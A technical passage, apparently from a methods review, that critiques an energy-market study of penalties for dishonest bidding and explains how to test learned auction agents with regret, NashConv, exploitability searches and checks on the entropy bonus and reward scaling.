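In the earlier second-price auction, a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. If the item is divisible and α = 0.9, an honest bidder gets nine tenths of it, worth 9, and pays 6.3, for a surplus of 2.7. Bidding above 10 doesn't change this, and bidding below 7 loses the surplus. At α = 0.5, the surplus is 1.5 and the same reasoning applies.

Lavi and Swamy use this property to build a class of mechanisms in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*. They first solve an easier version of the allocation problem in which agents can receive fractions of items. They then scale down the solution and the VCG prices together, which leaves honesty optimal, and run a lottery over whole-item allocations whose average is the scaled solution. In the resulting approximate mechanism, honesty maximises each agent's expected payoff without any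 penalty.

If the energy simulator worked like this, the limit (1 − α)W* would still hold, but the actual gain from lying would be zero at every α. A payoff maximiser would then bid honestly at Π = 0, even with α = 0.5.

Other ways of reducing the allocation could make lying profitable. If each extra unit of electricity is worth less than the one before, the scaling factor that brings welfare down to α times its maximum depends on the reported values, so a household might be able to shift the factor in its favour. If the operator drops whole trades, the bids may influence which trades it drops, as in the market with 100 buyers. Shao and Shimizu allow for diminishing values in their theory, but each household in the simulation bids a single price for a quantity, which suggests a constant value per unit. They do not specify when the operator drops trades and when it scales them down, or how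 it finds the scaling factor, so the paper does not give enough detail to determine whether households could ever have profited by lying.

If lying were never profitable, something else would have to explain why the smallest sufficient penalty fell as α rose, possibly the strength of the learning signal. Under pure scaling, a household's loss from bidding badly is proportional to α, so the auction pushes learning towards honesty 1.8 times as hard at α = 0.9 as at α = 0.5. The entropy bonus, which keeps bids random, does not scale with α. If learning needs a certain total push to overcome the bonus, and the penalty has to supply whatever the auction does not, then the required penalty falls linearly as α rises, as the formula also predicts.

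This explanation is speculative and depends on details such as whether the training code rescales rewards. But the same mechanism would produce a similar trend in an auction where households never gain by lying, so the trend alone is weak evidence that the households were responding to a gain from lying.

### What the honesty measure picks up

Shao and Shimizu found that a larger tolerance ε reduced the smallest sufficient penalty. They list this among the patterns that are "qualitatively consistent" with the theory, although ε does not appear in the formula.

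A simpler explanation is that a wider tolerance gives the same bids a higher score, because a bid counts as honest if it is within ε of the true valuation. Suppose a household's bids miss its valuation by a normally distributed error with mean zero.

| Tolerance ε | Share of bids that pass if the error has standard deviation 1 | Largest standard deviation at which 90% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.30 |
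| 1.0 | 68% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 0.91 |
| 2.0 | 95% | 1.22 |

With a standard deviation of 1, this household fails the 90% criterion at ε = 1.5 and passes at ε = 2 without changing its behaviour. For any fixed set of bids, measured honesty stays the same or rises as ε increases, whatever the incentives are.

Errors like these are quite likely because the policies are random by design and a household's observations do not include its marginal valuation. The network has to estimate the valuation from observations such as the load, the battery charge and the time of day. A household that estimates its valuation badly therefore gets the same score as one that estimates it accurately but misreports it. The reporting game avoids this problem because it gives the agent the private fact directly.

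The penalty also applies to exactly the behaviour the experimenters measured. When detection is certain, a household loses Π for each bid that counts as dishonest, and only for those bids. If 30% of its bids are dishonest and Π is 5, it loses an average of 1.5 per slot. PPO was in effect training the households on the honesty score, weighted by Π. The score should rise with Π even if there were no auction and households received only the penalties. Such a run would be a useful control because it would show how much of the curve comes from the penalty alone.

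Imposing this penalty requires the operator to know every household's true valuation, which is what the auction is supposed to reveal. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) covers the more realistic case where the designer cannot observe true demand. Each household's penalty depends on its own report and on the reports of others, so the expected penalty for an honest household is only approximately zero, and its upper limit rises with the strength of the penalty. In Shao and Shimizu's theorem, honest households never pay a penalty, but an operator who used their threshold in a real market would also have to consider how much honest households would lose to mistaken penalties.

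The plans also did not vary the detection probability ρ, so they could not test one of the formula's clearest predictions, that halving ρ should double the penalty needed to remove a given gain from lying.

Plan B did vary the discount factor γ, which has no role in the formula because the penalty arrives in the same slot as the lie. A larger γ sped up learning and reduced misreporting. These results do not support the formula, although Shao and Shimizu count them as matching the theorem. The faster learning may have nothing to do with incentives. The drop in misreporting could also come from the batteries, since electricity a household buys now affects what it can sell later, whereas the proof treats each round as separate.

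### How much the fit should persuade

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, the psychologists Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that a close match between a theory and data reveals little by itself. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how much the data vary, and whether other plausible results would have contradicted the theory.

Without a value for C, the formula predicts only that the required penalty is proportional to 1 − α, and so is five times as large at α = 0.5 as at α = 0.9. Shao and Shimizu found that the required penalty was 3 to 4 times Π₀ at α = 0.5, so the formula implies 0.6 to 0.8 times Π₀ at α = 0.9. They report that the penalty at α = 0.9 was often below Π₀, which is consistent with the formula. But this does not rule out a penalty proportional to 1 − α², which would be roughly 0.8 to 1 times Π₀, or one proportional to (1 − α)², which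 would be 0.12 to 0.16 times Π₀. Comparing the predicted and measured penalties at all five values of α would be a much stricter test.

The results are averages over an unspecified number of seeds, and runs near the transition between honest and dishonest behaviour varied more than the others. The smallest sufficient penalty lies in that transition by definition, so the results are least certain in the range that matters most for estimating it.

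Chance is a poor explanation for the trend in α, because five penalties in random order would be strictly decreasing only once in 120 times, but the cause remains open. Building on Roberts and Pashler's argument, Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, counts a test as strong if the theory could plausibly have failed it. It is hard to see how the honesty score could have failed to rise with a penalty on dishonest bids, so that result is a weak test. The prediction that households would need twice the penalty at half the detection rate is a stronger test because it could easily have failed.

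The study does show that households trained under larger penalties bid closer to their valuations, and that in Plan C this behaviour persisted after Shao and Shimizu froze the policies. The required penalty was several times larger at low α than at high α, which is useful to know for anyone who wants honest bidding in a similar simulation. Doubling the network width made little difference. The claim that the results are robust to the entropy coefficient is more doubtful, because too little entropy left persistent misreports, and the entropy bonus competes with the penalty and so can move the threshold.

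Of the five claims, the results are reasonable evidence for a loose version of matching. They are also some evidence for the retraining claim, although Plan C started training at each higher penalty from policies trained at a lower one. None of the plans included a search for profitable deviations or an examination of the networks' internals. A frozen policy could not have reacted to a change in the penalty, because it did not observe the penalty. Shao and Shimizu also conclude that learning agents "respond predictably to this incentive structure". This wording is closer to the evidence than "internalize", provided that "respond" describes the whole training process.

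### Checks to run before training

An experimenter can settle many of these doubts before training any agents by calculating what each report would earn. In the reporting game, this takes one line of arithmetic. For auctions, *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) gives a method that needs only a sample of participants' private values. The experimenter chooses a finite grid of true values and possible reports, calculates how much each misreport would gain on average over the sample, and takes the largest average as the estimate of how much a participant could gain by misreporting.

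For one household in the energy market, 21 possible valuations and 21 possible reported prices make 441 pairs. The allocation and payments depend on the household's reported price, not its true valuation, so the same cleared auctions can be used for all 21 valuations. With 1,000 samples of the other households' values, the operator has to clear the auction 21 × 1,000 = 21,000 times, which should be manageable with a dozen households.

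The main danger is that the best lie falls between the grid points. Auction payoffs can jump, for example when a bid just exceeds a rival's. Balcan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true maximum for several common auctions, as long as the jumps are not too concentrated. In a first-price auction, quadrupling the sample size roughly halves the error limit. The market with 100 buyers is harder because the jump is always at the honest bid, so the grid should also include reports very close to the truth.

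The experimenter should make this calculation with Π = 0 and treat lies inside and outside the tolerance separately. Suppose that for some valuation the best lie outside the tolerance gains 3 and the best one inside it gains 0.6. With ρ = 0.8, a payoff maximiser gives up the large lie once Π exceeds (3 − 0.6)/0.8 = 3, but it switches to the small lie instead of reporting honestly, and no penalty will change that. The honesty measure would count this household as honest. Repeating the calculation at each α gives a predicted curve based on actual gains rather than a ceiling.

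The same numbers show whether any lie is profitable. The table compares two possible simulators, one in which the best lie gains the full (1 − α)C and one that only scales down linear payoffs. Lies within the tolerance are assumed to gain nothing.

| | Lies gain (1 − α)C | Pure scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain at α = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gain at α = 0.9 | 0.1C | 0 |
| Largest gain at α = 0.5 | 0.5C | 0 |
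| Penalty needed at α = 0.5, ρ = 1 | 0.5C | 0 |
| Penalty needed at α = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | C | 0 |

The row for α = 1 checks the code. Exact VCG leaves nothing to gain from lying, so a positive gain there means there is an error in the allocation or the payments. If the gain is also zero at every other α, training cannot show whether the penalty deters profitable lies, and the experimenter needs a different simulator.

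Batteries complicate the calculation because a bid can pay off hours later. One solution is to script a strategy for a whole day and compare its earnings with those from truthful bidding. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated power markets for testing learning agents, includes such a comparison. In one of its markets, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade in a double auction every 15 minutes. The best learned policies reduced a household's average daily cost from €1.20 under truthful bidding to between €0.69 and €0.77.

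To understand the learned strategies, the researchers put some households on a fixed schedule that charged the battery from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharged it from 18:00 to 22:00. A single household on this schedule gained about €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as more households joined, because their trades changed the market price, and it became negative at around 210 to 240 households. The schedule didn't involve misreporting, but the same method works for scripted misreports. Because the gain can depend on what other households do, the experimenter should measure it both when the others are honest and when some of them also misreport.

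All the constants need to be fixed before training starts, including α, ε, ρ, the range of penalties, the entropy coefficient, the number of seeds and the share of honest bids that counts as success. C also needs to be fixed if the prediction uses it. Shao and Shimizu explain how to estimate C by simulating honest trading many times and recording the largest change in welfare when one household is absent. Reporting this estimate alongside Plan C's results would make them much easier to interpret.

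*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares searching over training settings for a desired result with "p-hacking", analysing the same data in many ways until something looks significant. It proposes making the range of settings part of the hypothesis. An entropy coefficient chosen because it puts the threshold in the right place is a free parameter, even though it does not appear in the formula.

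*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes that researchers complete a time-stamped protocol before going further, but accepts that they may have to depart from it. Pilot runs are compatible with such a protocol if the experimenter uses them only to choose settings and runs the test itself on new seeds.

For the reporting game, such a protocol could predict how fresh agents will behave at two detection rates. The threshold penalty doubles from 3.75 to 7.5 when the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Learning is slow near a threshold, so the protocol should use penalties some distance from it. At a detection rate of 0.8, agents should misreport when they train at Π = 2.5 and be honest at Π = 5. At 0.4, they should misreport at Π = 5 and be honest at Π = 10, so a penalty of 5 should produce opposite behaviour at the two rates. The margin is −1 or 1 in each case.

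## Measuring what an agent could still gain by deviating

Shao and Shimizu scored their traders' bids for honesty, but did not check whether a trader could have earned more by bidding differently. To check this, an experimenter holds the behaviour of all agents but one fixed, looks for a better strategy for that agent, and records how much more that strategy earns.

### Regret, NashConv and exploitability

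Let uᵢ(π) be agent i's expected payoff when every agent follows its policy, and let π₋ᵢ stand for the policies of all agents except i. The agent's regret is

regretᵢ = max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where the maximum runs over every policy π′ᵢ that the agent could use. A policy that reaches the maximum is a best response. NashConv is the sum of the regrets:

NashConv = regret₁ + regret₂ + … + regretₙ.

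It is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Researchers also report "exploitability", but define it differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same average and points out that an average of ε still lets one of n players gain as much as nε. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest regret of any single agent.

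Suppose ten agents play the reporting game at Π = 5, and nine always report honestly and one always misreports. The misreporting agent's regret is 1 and the others' is 0. Exploitability is 0.1 if defined as the average regret and 1 if defined as the maximum, so it is safest to publish every agent's regret.

Corecco and colleagues also let the payoff include a bonus for randomness. If the bonus had a weight of 0.5 in the reporting game, the best policy at Π = 5 would be honest only 88% of the time. Its exploitability would be zero under this definition, but it would lose about 0.12 a round in the designer's payoffs.

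### Running the test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze every agent's policy.
2. Pick one agent and measure its average payoff in the true game, with the designer's payments and penalties but no entropy bonus or other training aid.
3. Compute a best response for that agent while the others keep their frozen policies. If the game is too large for this, train a new policy for the agent instead.
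4. Measure the new policy's average payoff in the true game, on new rounds, and subtract the payoff from step 2.
5. Put the original policy back and repeat the process for each of the other agents.

Freezing the other agents makes step 3 easier than the original training. As Timbers and colleagues note, this turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, so the environment no longer shifts while the agent learns. Step 4 needs new rounds because the best policy's score on one set of rounds is probably partly due to luck.

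The experimenter also has to decide which version of the policy to freeze. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) trained bidders for simulated company takeovers. In one auction, PPO's final policy had an exploitability of 0.052, while the average of its policies over the second half of training had an exploitability of 0.021. Either number is legitimate, but each applies only to the policy it was measured on.

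Naboulsi's study also shows why the payoffs in step 2 matter. In most of its comparisons between algorithms, each bidder's payoff is its own profit minus its rival's, because exploitability is easy to compute in a two-player zero-sum game. This payoff rewards a bidder for lowering its rival's profit, which the real auction does not do. Naboulsi therefore solved the auction again with each bidder's own profit as the payoff before drawing economic conclusions.

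In the energy market, the test would train one household against the frozen policies of the 5 to 11 others, once with the penalty and once without, to check whether honesty is optimal because of the penalty.

### Low regret near the threshold

In the reporting game, an agent's regret is the probability that it makes the worse choice times the size of the margin.

| Share of honest reports | Regret at Π = 2 | Regret at Π = 3.8 | Regret at Π = 5 |
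|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

A policy that always lies at Π = 3.8 has less regret than one that is honest 90% of the time at Π = 5. If the experimenter accepts regret up to 0.05, every policy passes at Π = 3.8, so passing there does not show how the agent behaves.

More generally, an agent with a regret of at most ε makes the worse choice no more than ε/|margin| of the time. A regret of 0.05 therefore guarantees at least 95% honest reports at Π = 5, but at Π = 3.8 the regret would have to be 0.002 or less to guarantee the same. Experimenters who want to infer honesty from regret should test well away from the threshold and also report the share of honest reports.

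The same gap appears in less artificial games. In *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions*, Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026) studied auctions where the price rises in rounds and bidders pay a fee each time they stay in. Before training any bidders, they worked out the theoretical prediction and confirmed that no bidder could gain by departing from it. They then trained bidders and computed their exact best responses. All 150 sets of learned strategies met the standard for low regret, and 141 came within five percentage points of the predicted probabilities of staying in. The other nine were off by up to 12 points, although no bidder in them could gain more than 0.00025 by deviating.

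All nine came from four-bidder auctions in which the seller reimbursed no fees. In these auctions, the theory mostly predicts that bidders randomise between staying and leaving. They do this only when both choices pay the same, so getting the probabilities slightly wrong lowers their payoff very little. Nelson and colleagues also point out that some situations in these auctions are rare, so a large mistake in one of them hardly affects an average.

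A low average regret can hide an incentive to misreport in rare situations. Suppose the scarcity that raises the gain from misreporting to 6 occurs in 1% of rounds, and the agent can see it. At Π = 5, an agent that stays honest gives up 2 in each of these rounds, but its average regret is only 0.02. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, distinguish ex ante regret, which averages over everything the agent might privately know, from ex interim regret, which takes that knowledge as given. A designer who wants honest reports in every situation needs to measure ex interim regret, which is 2 in the scarce rounds.

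### Why a search can miss a profitable deviation

When the experimenter trains a best response instead of computing one, the measured gain is only a lower bound on regret. If the new policy earns 0.3 more than the old one, regret is at least 0.3. If the new policy earns nothing more, either no better policy exists or training failed to find one.

Timbers and colleagues measured how much a search can miss by running their own search against simple poker players whose weaknesses they could calculate. They compared it with local best response, an older method that looks only a few moves ahead and uses a hand-written rule to estimate how good a position is. The gains are in big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per game.

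| Opponent | Largest possible gain | Learned search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned search found 99% of the possible gain against the random player but only 69% against the player who always calls. The local method did well against the second player because its hand-written rule assumes that the opponent always calls. Since both methods give lower bounds, an experimenter can run both and keep the larger number.

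The choice of network also affects how much of the possible gain a search finds. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, a search that stored every situation separately found 99.6% of the possible gain against a random player, while one that used a neural network found 86%.

A search is most likely to fail where the original training failed, particularly if it uses the same algorithm. Suppose an agent has become stuck at Π = 5, reporting honestly only once in a thousand rounds, so that its regret is almost 1. If the experimenter starts the search from a copy of this policy and trains it with a policy-gradient method, the gradient towards honesty is about 250 times weaker than it would be at 50% honesty. The search may stop before the policy has changed and return a regret of zero. Starting from a new network would probably avoid this, and so would testing a scripted deviation such as "always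 report honestly", which takes almost no compute.

Experimenters can also test the search itself by planting a profitable deviation of known size. The simplest test in the reporting game uses a policy that is honest 90% of the time at Π = 5, for which the search should return 0.1. A harder test changes the inspector so that it never checks reports about one quantity, which comes up in 1% of rounds. An honest agent could now gain 3 in each of those rounds by lying, so its regret is 0.03. If the search returns zero here, it cannot detect loopholes this rare, so a result of zero in the original game doesn't rule them out.

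Naboulsi calibrated a learned search against exact exploitability before using it on an auction too large to solve. In that auction, the measured exploitability of bidders trained with PPO was the smallest the search could resolve, which Naboulsi reports as a lower bound, "not a Nash certificate". A search that finds a one-step lie may still miss a plan to charge a battery in the morning and misreport in the evening, so the deviations planted to test it should be about as complicated as the ones the experimenter is worried about.

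### Putting an upper limit on regret

Showing that regret is low requires an upper bound on it, which the experimenter can get in a small enough game by checking every possible deviation. This can be feasible even in games with millions of distinguishable situations. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote code that computes exact exploitability for games of this size in under two minutes, and used it to compare algorithms over 7,000 training runs.

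Auctions are harder because values and bids can be any number in a range. Balcan and colleagues' grid method assumed that everyone else bids honestly. Pieroth and Sandholm extend it to rivals who bid strategically. Their guarantee requires that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as a bidder's value changes. If a rival bids exactly 5 for a wide range of values, bidding slightly more than 5 suddenly wins in all of those cases, and a grid can easily miss such a jump.

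The gain from deviating is harder to measure in auctions with several rounds, because a deviation in one round changes what happens later. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, trained bidders with PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, then checked them by dividing observations and actions into a grid and searching the resulting tree of possibilities. They prove that the error of this check shrinks with a finer grid and more samples, provided strategies have no sudden jumps. They first tested the whole procedure on games with known equilibria.

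Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, applied the same check to 1,200 training runs in which three firms set prices over four rounds. No firm could gain more than 0.032 by deviating. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and four rounds was the limit with a grid of 32 points. A day in the energy market has 24 slots, so this method could not verify the households' policies without a much coarser grid or a simpler game.

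The study also reports each firm's regret as a share of the most it could have earned. For some firms this share reached 100% even though their absolute regret was 0.001 or less, because those firms could earn almost nothing whatever they did. Absolute regret is safer to report when an agent's best payoff may be close to zero.

Other methods give stricter guarantees but require more computation. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) covers auctions whose rules are a neural network. It uses integer programming to bound the largest regret for a given set of valuations. Earlier work used a gradient search, which could miss the most profitable lie. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) proves a strict upper bound on the gain from deviating in auctions held one after another. Its practical version estimates some of the bound's inputs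 with another search, so the guarantee depends on how well that search works. Computing the strategies took 22 core hours with three bidders and two rounds, and 176 with five bidders and four rounds.

### Learned bidders in spectrum auctions

*Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) is probably the most useful worked example for an experimenter. It covers clock auctions, which governments use to sell radio licences. The auctioneer announces prices, bidders say how many licences of each kind they want, and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. Bidders sometimes ask to drop licences at the same time, and the auctioneer cannot grant every request without leaving licences unsold. d'Eon and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters if the auctioneer handles these requests one bidder at a time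 or one licence at a time.

They trained bidders with PPO and with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), which tracks how much better each action would have done in each situation. Two changes to training made the results easier to interpret. They added small rewards for straightforward bids, because a learner otherwise has no reason to choose between actions with the same payoff. In the MCCFR runs, they also made opponents "tremble", or act at random 1% of the time, to discourage strategies that work only if the other side plays perfectly. They removed both changes before measuring NashConv, so the results are for the original auction.

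In a separate comparison with 100 MCCFR runs per version, the tie-breaking rewards lowered NashConv early in training and led to exact equilibria more often. Trembling raised NashConv early on and made no difference later.

The main experiment had two bidders and 1,000 runs, covering every combination of 25 sets of bidder valuations, two auction rules, two algorithms and ten seeds. NashConv was at most 0.1 in 976 runs and exactly zero in 904. For comparison, bidders who asked for the most profitable bundle at current prices had a NashConv between 0.18 and 3.10 in the games with the largest number of possible valuations.

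These figures describe rounded policies. After training, d'Eon and colleagues made each bidder always take its most likely action, which greatly reduced the computation needed for exact NashConv. But rounding can change regret considerably. At Π = 5 in the reporting game, rounding reduces regret from 0.49 to 0 for a policy that is honest 51% of the time, but increases it from 0.51 to 1 for one that is honest 49% of the time.

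In games that reward unpredictability, rounding a policy to its most likely actions can be harmful even when the original policy is nearly optimal. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes an agent for competitive Pokémon battles. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, an opponent who knew the agent's strategy could gain only 0.0004 per decision when the agent played its full mixture of actions, but 0.117 when it always played its most likely action. An experimenter should therefore measure the policy that will be used. If that policy is random, a NashConv of zero for its rounded version is not enough to show that no player could gain by deviating.

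PPO's success in the main experiment also depended on tuning. d'Eon and colleagues tried 60 random combinations of settings, with 18 runs each, and many of them often produced policies with very high NashConv. The best combination kept NashConv below 0.1 in every run, and they used only that one afterwards. Choosing settings that produce low regret makes sense if the aim is to find equilibria, but it makes the results weaker evidence that PPO agents in general respond to an auction's incentives. The search varied the learning rate, entropy coefficient, network design and width together, so it is hard to say which mattered most, although eight of the ten best combinations shared a network design made for comparing bundles of licences.

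The same settings failed when d'Eon and colleagues added a third bidder and a fifth licence of one kind. They could compute NashConv within an hour for 37 of 50 PPO runs, and it was above 3 in almost all of these and above 10 in most. They suspect that PPO needed retuning for the larger game. MCCFR did much better in the 46 runs they could check, with NashConv at exactly zero in 36 and never above 0.03, but another 54 runs went unchecked. Their comparison of the two auction rules with three bidders includes those unchecked runs, so it is less reliable than the two-bidder comparison.

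Handling requests one licence at a time could produce longer auctions, higher revenue and lower welfare when there were two bidders, each with three or more possible valuations. Some games had several equilibria, and NashConv cannot be used to choose between them because it is zero for all of them. If d'Eon and colleagues had sampled only one equilibrium from each game, they warn that they "would have drawn very different conclusions". They recommend reporting the whole range of outcomes instead of the average, because the learning algorithm partly determines how often each equilibrium turns up.

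They discarded the 24 runs with a NashConv above 0.1, which is reasonable for a study of what happens in equilibrium. In a study of whether training makes agents follow an incentive, the experimenter should count those runs as failures.

### What zero regret leaves open

Zero regret means that an agent's behaviour is optimal in the current game, given what the others do, but it does not explain why the agent behaves that way. The habitually honest agent, the penalty avoider and the payoff maximiser all have zero regret at Π = 5, so a more accurate search for deviations would not distinguish them.

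Positive regret is also ambiguous. An agent with a regret of 0.1 at Π = 5 might ignore the penalty and misreport 10% of the time for no particular reason. Or it might weigh the penalty correctly but sometimes choose at random because training rewarded it for doing so.

Ordinary regret also doesn't measure what an agent would do in situations that never come up. d'Eon and colleagues note that a learned bidder could threaten to push prices to unprofitable levels unless its rival cooperates. If the rival always cooperates, the bidder never carries out the threat, and NashConv can be zero even though carrying it out would be a mistake. Similarly, an agent trained and tested only at Π = 5 never encounters another penalty, so its regret would be the same whether it kept reporting honestly at Π = 2 or started to lie.

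## Varying entropy regularisation

An agent trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the theory's prediction even if training worked perfectly, because the bonus, weighted by β, rewards randomness. An experimenter who sees an agent misreport 10% of the time therefore needs to know how much misreporting the bonus would produce by itself.

The bonus changes both which policies training reaches and which policy is best. The first effect can bring behaviour closer to the theory, because an agent that keeps trying both actions is less likely to get stuck with the worse one. The second effect moves behaviour away from the theory. A sweep over β that records only whether agents became honest cannot separate the two effects.

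### How the bonus changes what training finds

In the one-number policy for the reporting game, θ is the log-odds of an honest report, ln(p/(1 − p)). With the bonus, the expected push on θ is

p(1 − p) × (margin − βθ).

Suppose an agent has drifted into reporting honestly only 1% of the time, so that θ is −4.6. At Π = 5 the margin is 1, and an entropy bonus with β = 0.1 adds 0.46 to it, which makes the push towards honesty 46% stronger. At Π = 3.8 the margin is 0.04, and the same bonus makes the push more than 12 times as strong.

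The entropy bonus pushes this agent towards honesty even when misreporting is the better choice. At Π = 3.5, where misreporting is better by 0.2, the push continues until the agent reports honestly 12% of the time.

In larger problems, training can get stuck at local optima, which are policies that no small change can improve. The bonus may also remove some of these. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) cites experiments in which entropy smoothed the training objective and reduced the number of local optima. Getting stuck at a local optimum could explain why Shao and Shimizu's traders kept misreporting when β was very low.

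More entropy does not always solve the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on a task where a good policy is known from theory and can be used for comparison. The agent controls a search for a hidden string of bits. At each step it chooses how many candidate strings to generate, and its reward falls as the search evaluates more strings. With no entropy bonus (β = 0), PPO soon settled on a poor policy, generating the smallest possible number of candidates almost every time.

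Nguyen and colleagues then tried five coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on strings of 100 bits. The bonus stopped PPO from settling early, but training remained unstable, even with four times as many steps. An automated search over seven settings gave β = 0.115. These settings made training steadier, but the best policies for strings of 100 bits or more were slightly worse than those from the default settings.

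On strings of 300 bits, with no discounting of later rewards, PPO's best policy needed 8.5 evaluations per bit, compared with 6.3 for the rule derived from theory. A double deep Q-network needed only 6.0 with the same reward, so the reward did not cause PPO's poor result. Similarly, if agents in the reporting game misreported at Π = 5 for every β in a sweep, the penalty might still be large enough, and the experimenter should try another algorithm before concluding that the mechanism is at fault.

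### How the bonus moves the threshold

The second effect follows from the same formula. The push on θ is zero when βθ equals the margin, so the best policy reports honestly with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−margin/β)).

An agent that is honest 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so it needs a margin of β ln 9, or about 2.2β. In the reporting game, the penalty at which honesty reaches 90% is therefore

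Π = (3 + 2.2β)/0.8.

| β | Penalty needed for 90% honesty | Honest reports at Π = 2 | Honest reports at Π = 3.8 | Honest reports at Π = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.78 | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.30 | 0.1% | 55% | 99% |
| 1 | 6.50 | 20% | 51% | 73% |

Every agent in this table perfectly optimises its training objective. At β = 1 and Π = 5, the agent misreports 27% of the time because the entropy bonus makes misreporting worthwhile.

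The size of the shift also depends on how the experimenter defines success. If success means 99% honest reports, the required margin is 4.6β, so the threshold is 4.90 when β is 0.2. The threshold stays at 3.75 for every β if the cut-off is 50%.

Varying entropy regularisation over Shao and Shimizu's range of 0.005 to 0.02 would move the 90% threshold in the reporting game by less than 0.06, so a sweep that narrow could easily miss the effect. The shift in their auction depends on the size of the payoffs there, so it may not have been as small.

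In a game with several rounds, the experimenter also needs to know how the training code applies the bonus. Some programs reward randomness only in the current decision. Others add the bonus to the reward in every round, so the agent also benefits from reaching situations where it can act randomly later. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses this second version. At β = 1, a later decision between ten equally good actions is worth an extra ln 10, or about 2.3. An energy trader could then prefer a less profitable bid now because it leaves more options open for the evening. The two versions are the same in the reporting game because its rounds are independent.

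### Why a straight line survives at every coefficient

An experimenter might vary the gain from misreporting, train new agents at each value, and plot the smallest penalty that deters misreporting against the gain. The theory predicts a straight line without an entropy bonus. Adding the bonus keeps the line straight, because it raises the required penalty by the same amount at every gain.

| Gain from misreporting | Penalty needed without a bonus | Penalty needed at β = 1 |
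|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 6.50 |
| 6 | 7.50 | 10.25 |

In both columns, the required penalty rises by 1.25 for each extra unit of gain, so penalty and gain are perfectly correlated. Halving the detection rate also doubles the required penalty at every β. An experimenter who checks only for these two patterns would miss the bonus, which raises the line without changing its slope. Without a bonus, the line passes through zero, so five times the gain requires five times the penalty. At β = 1, raising the gain from 0.6 to 3 raises the required penalty only from 3.50 to 6.50, a factor of 1.9.

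We also can't tell from the line what kind of agent training has produced. Fresh copies of the one-number policy, which observes neither the gain nor the penalty, would trace it exactly, and so would policies that compare the expected penalty with the gain, if they trained with the same bonus.

A large β can even make an unresponsive agent look as if it adapts. The policy in the last row of the first table reports honestly 73% of the time at Π = 5. If that policy is frozen and the penalty drops to 2, misreporting earns more than honesty, and the agent earns an average of 0.38 a round. A frozen policy that always reports honestly earns 0. The first agent does better after the change only because it was already misreporting some of the time.

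Eysenbach and Levine prove more generally that training with an entropy bonus produces policies that still do reasonably well under a range of other reward functions, though they find that the coefficient has to be relatively large. An agent may therefore earn a high payoff after an incentive changes because its old policy already did reasonably well under many rewards, so a test of whether agents respond to the new incentive should compare their behaviour before and after the change.

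### Reward scaling changes the coefficient

The best policy depends on the margin divided by β, so a value of β means little without the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 10. If an experimenter switches from recording payoffs in euros to cents without changing β, the bonus becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the reward.

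Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, as Rudolph and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both did. This cancels a change of units in the policy update, but it also means that the bonus, in the designer's payoffs, is worth β times the standard deviation, which changes as the agent learns.

At Π = 4 in the reporting game, it falls from about 1.1 when the agent is honest half the time to about 0.5 when the agent is honest 90% of the time, because honest reports always earn the same amount. A β of 0.2 therefore acts like 0.23 at first and like 0.10 later. With large batches and accurate estimates of the average payoff, honesty would reach 90% at a penalty of about 4.03, compared with the 4.30 that the formula gives for a fixed coefficient of 0.2.

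Scaling rewards can also affect training in ways that do not involve the entropy bonus. When Nguyen and colleagues divided their rewards by the length of the string with β at 0, which removes the bonus, PPO kept changing its policy for longer but did not settle on a good one. The simplest way to get a clean comparison with the formula is to turn off all automatic rescaling. If training fails without it, the experimenter can record the standard deviation during training and use it to adjust the prediction.

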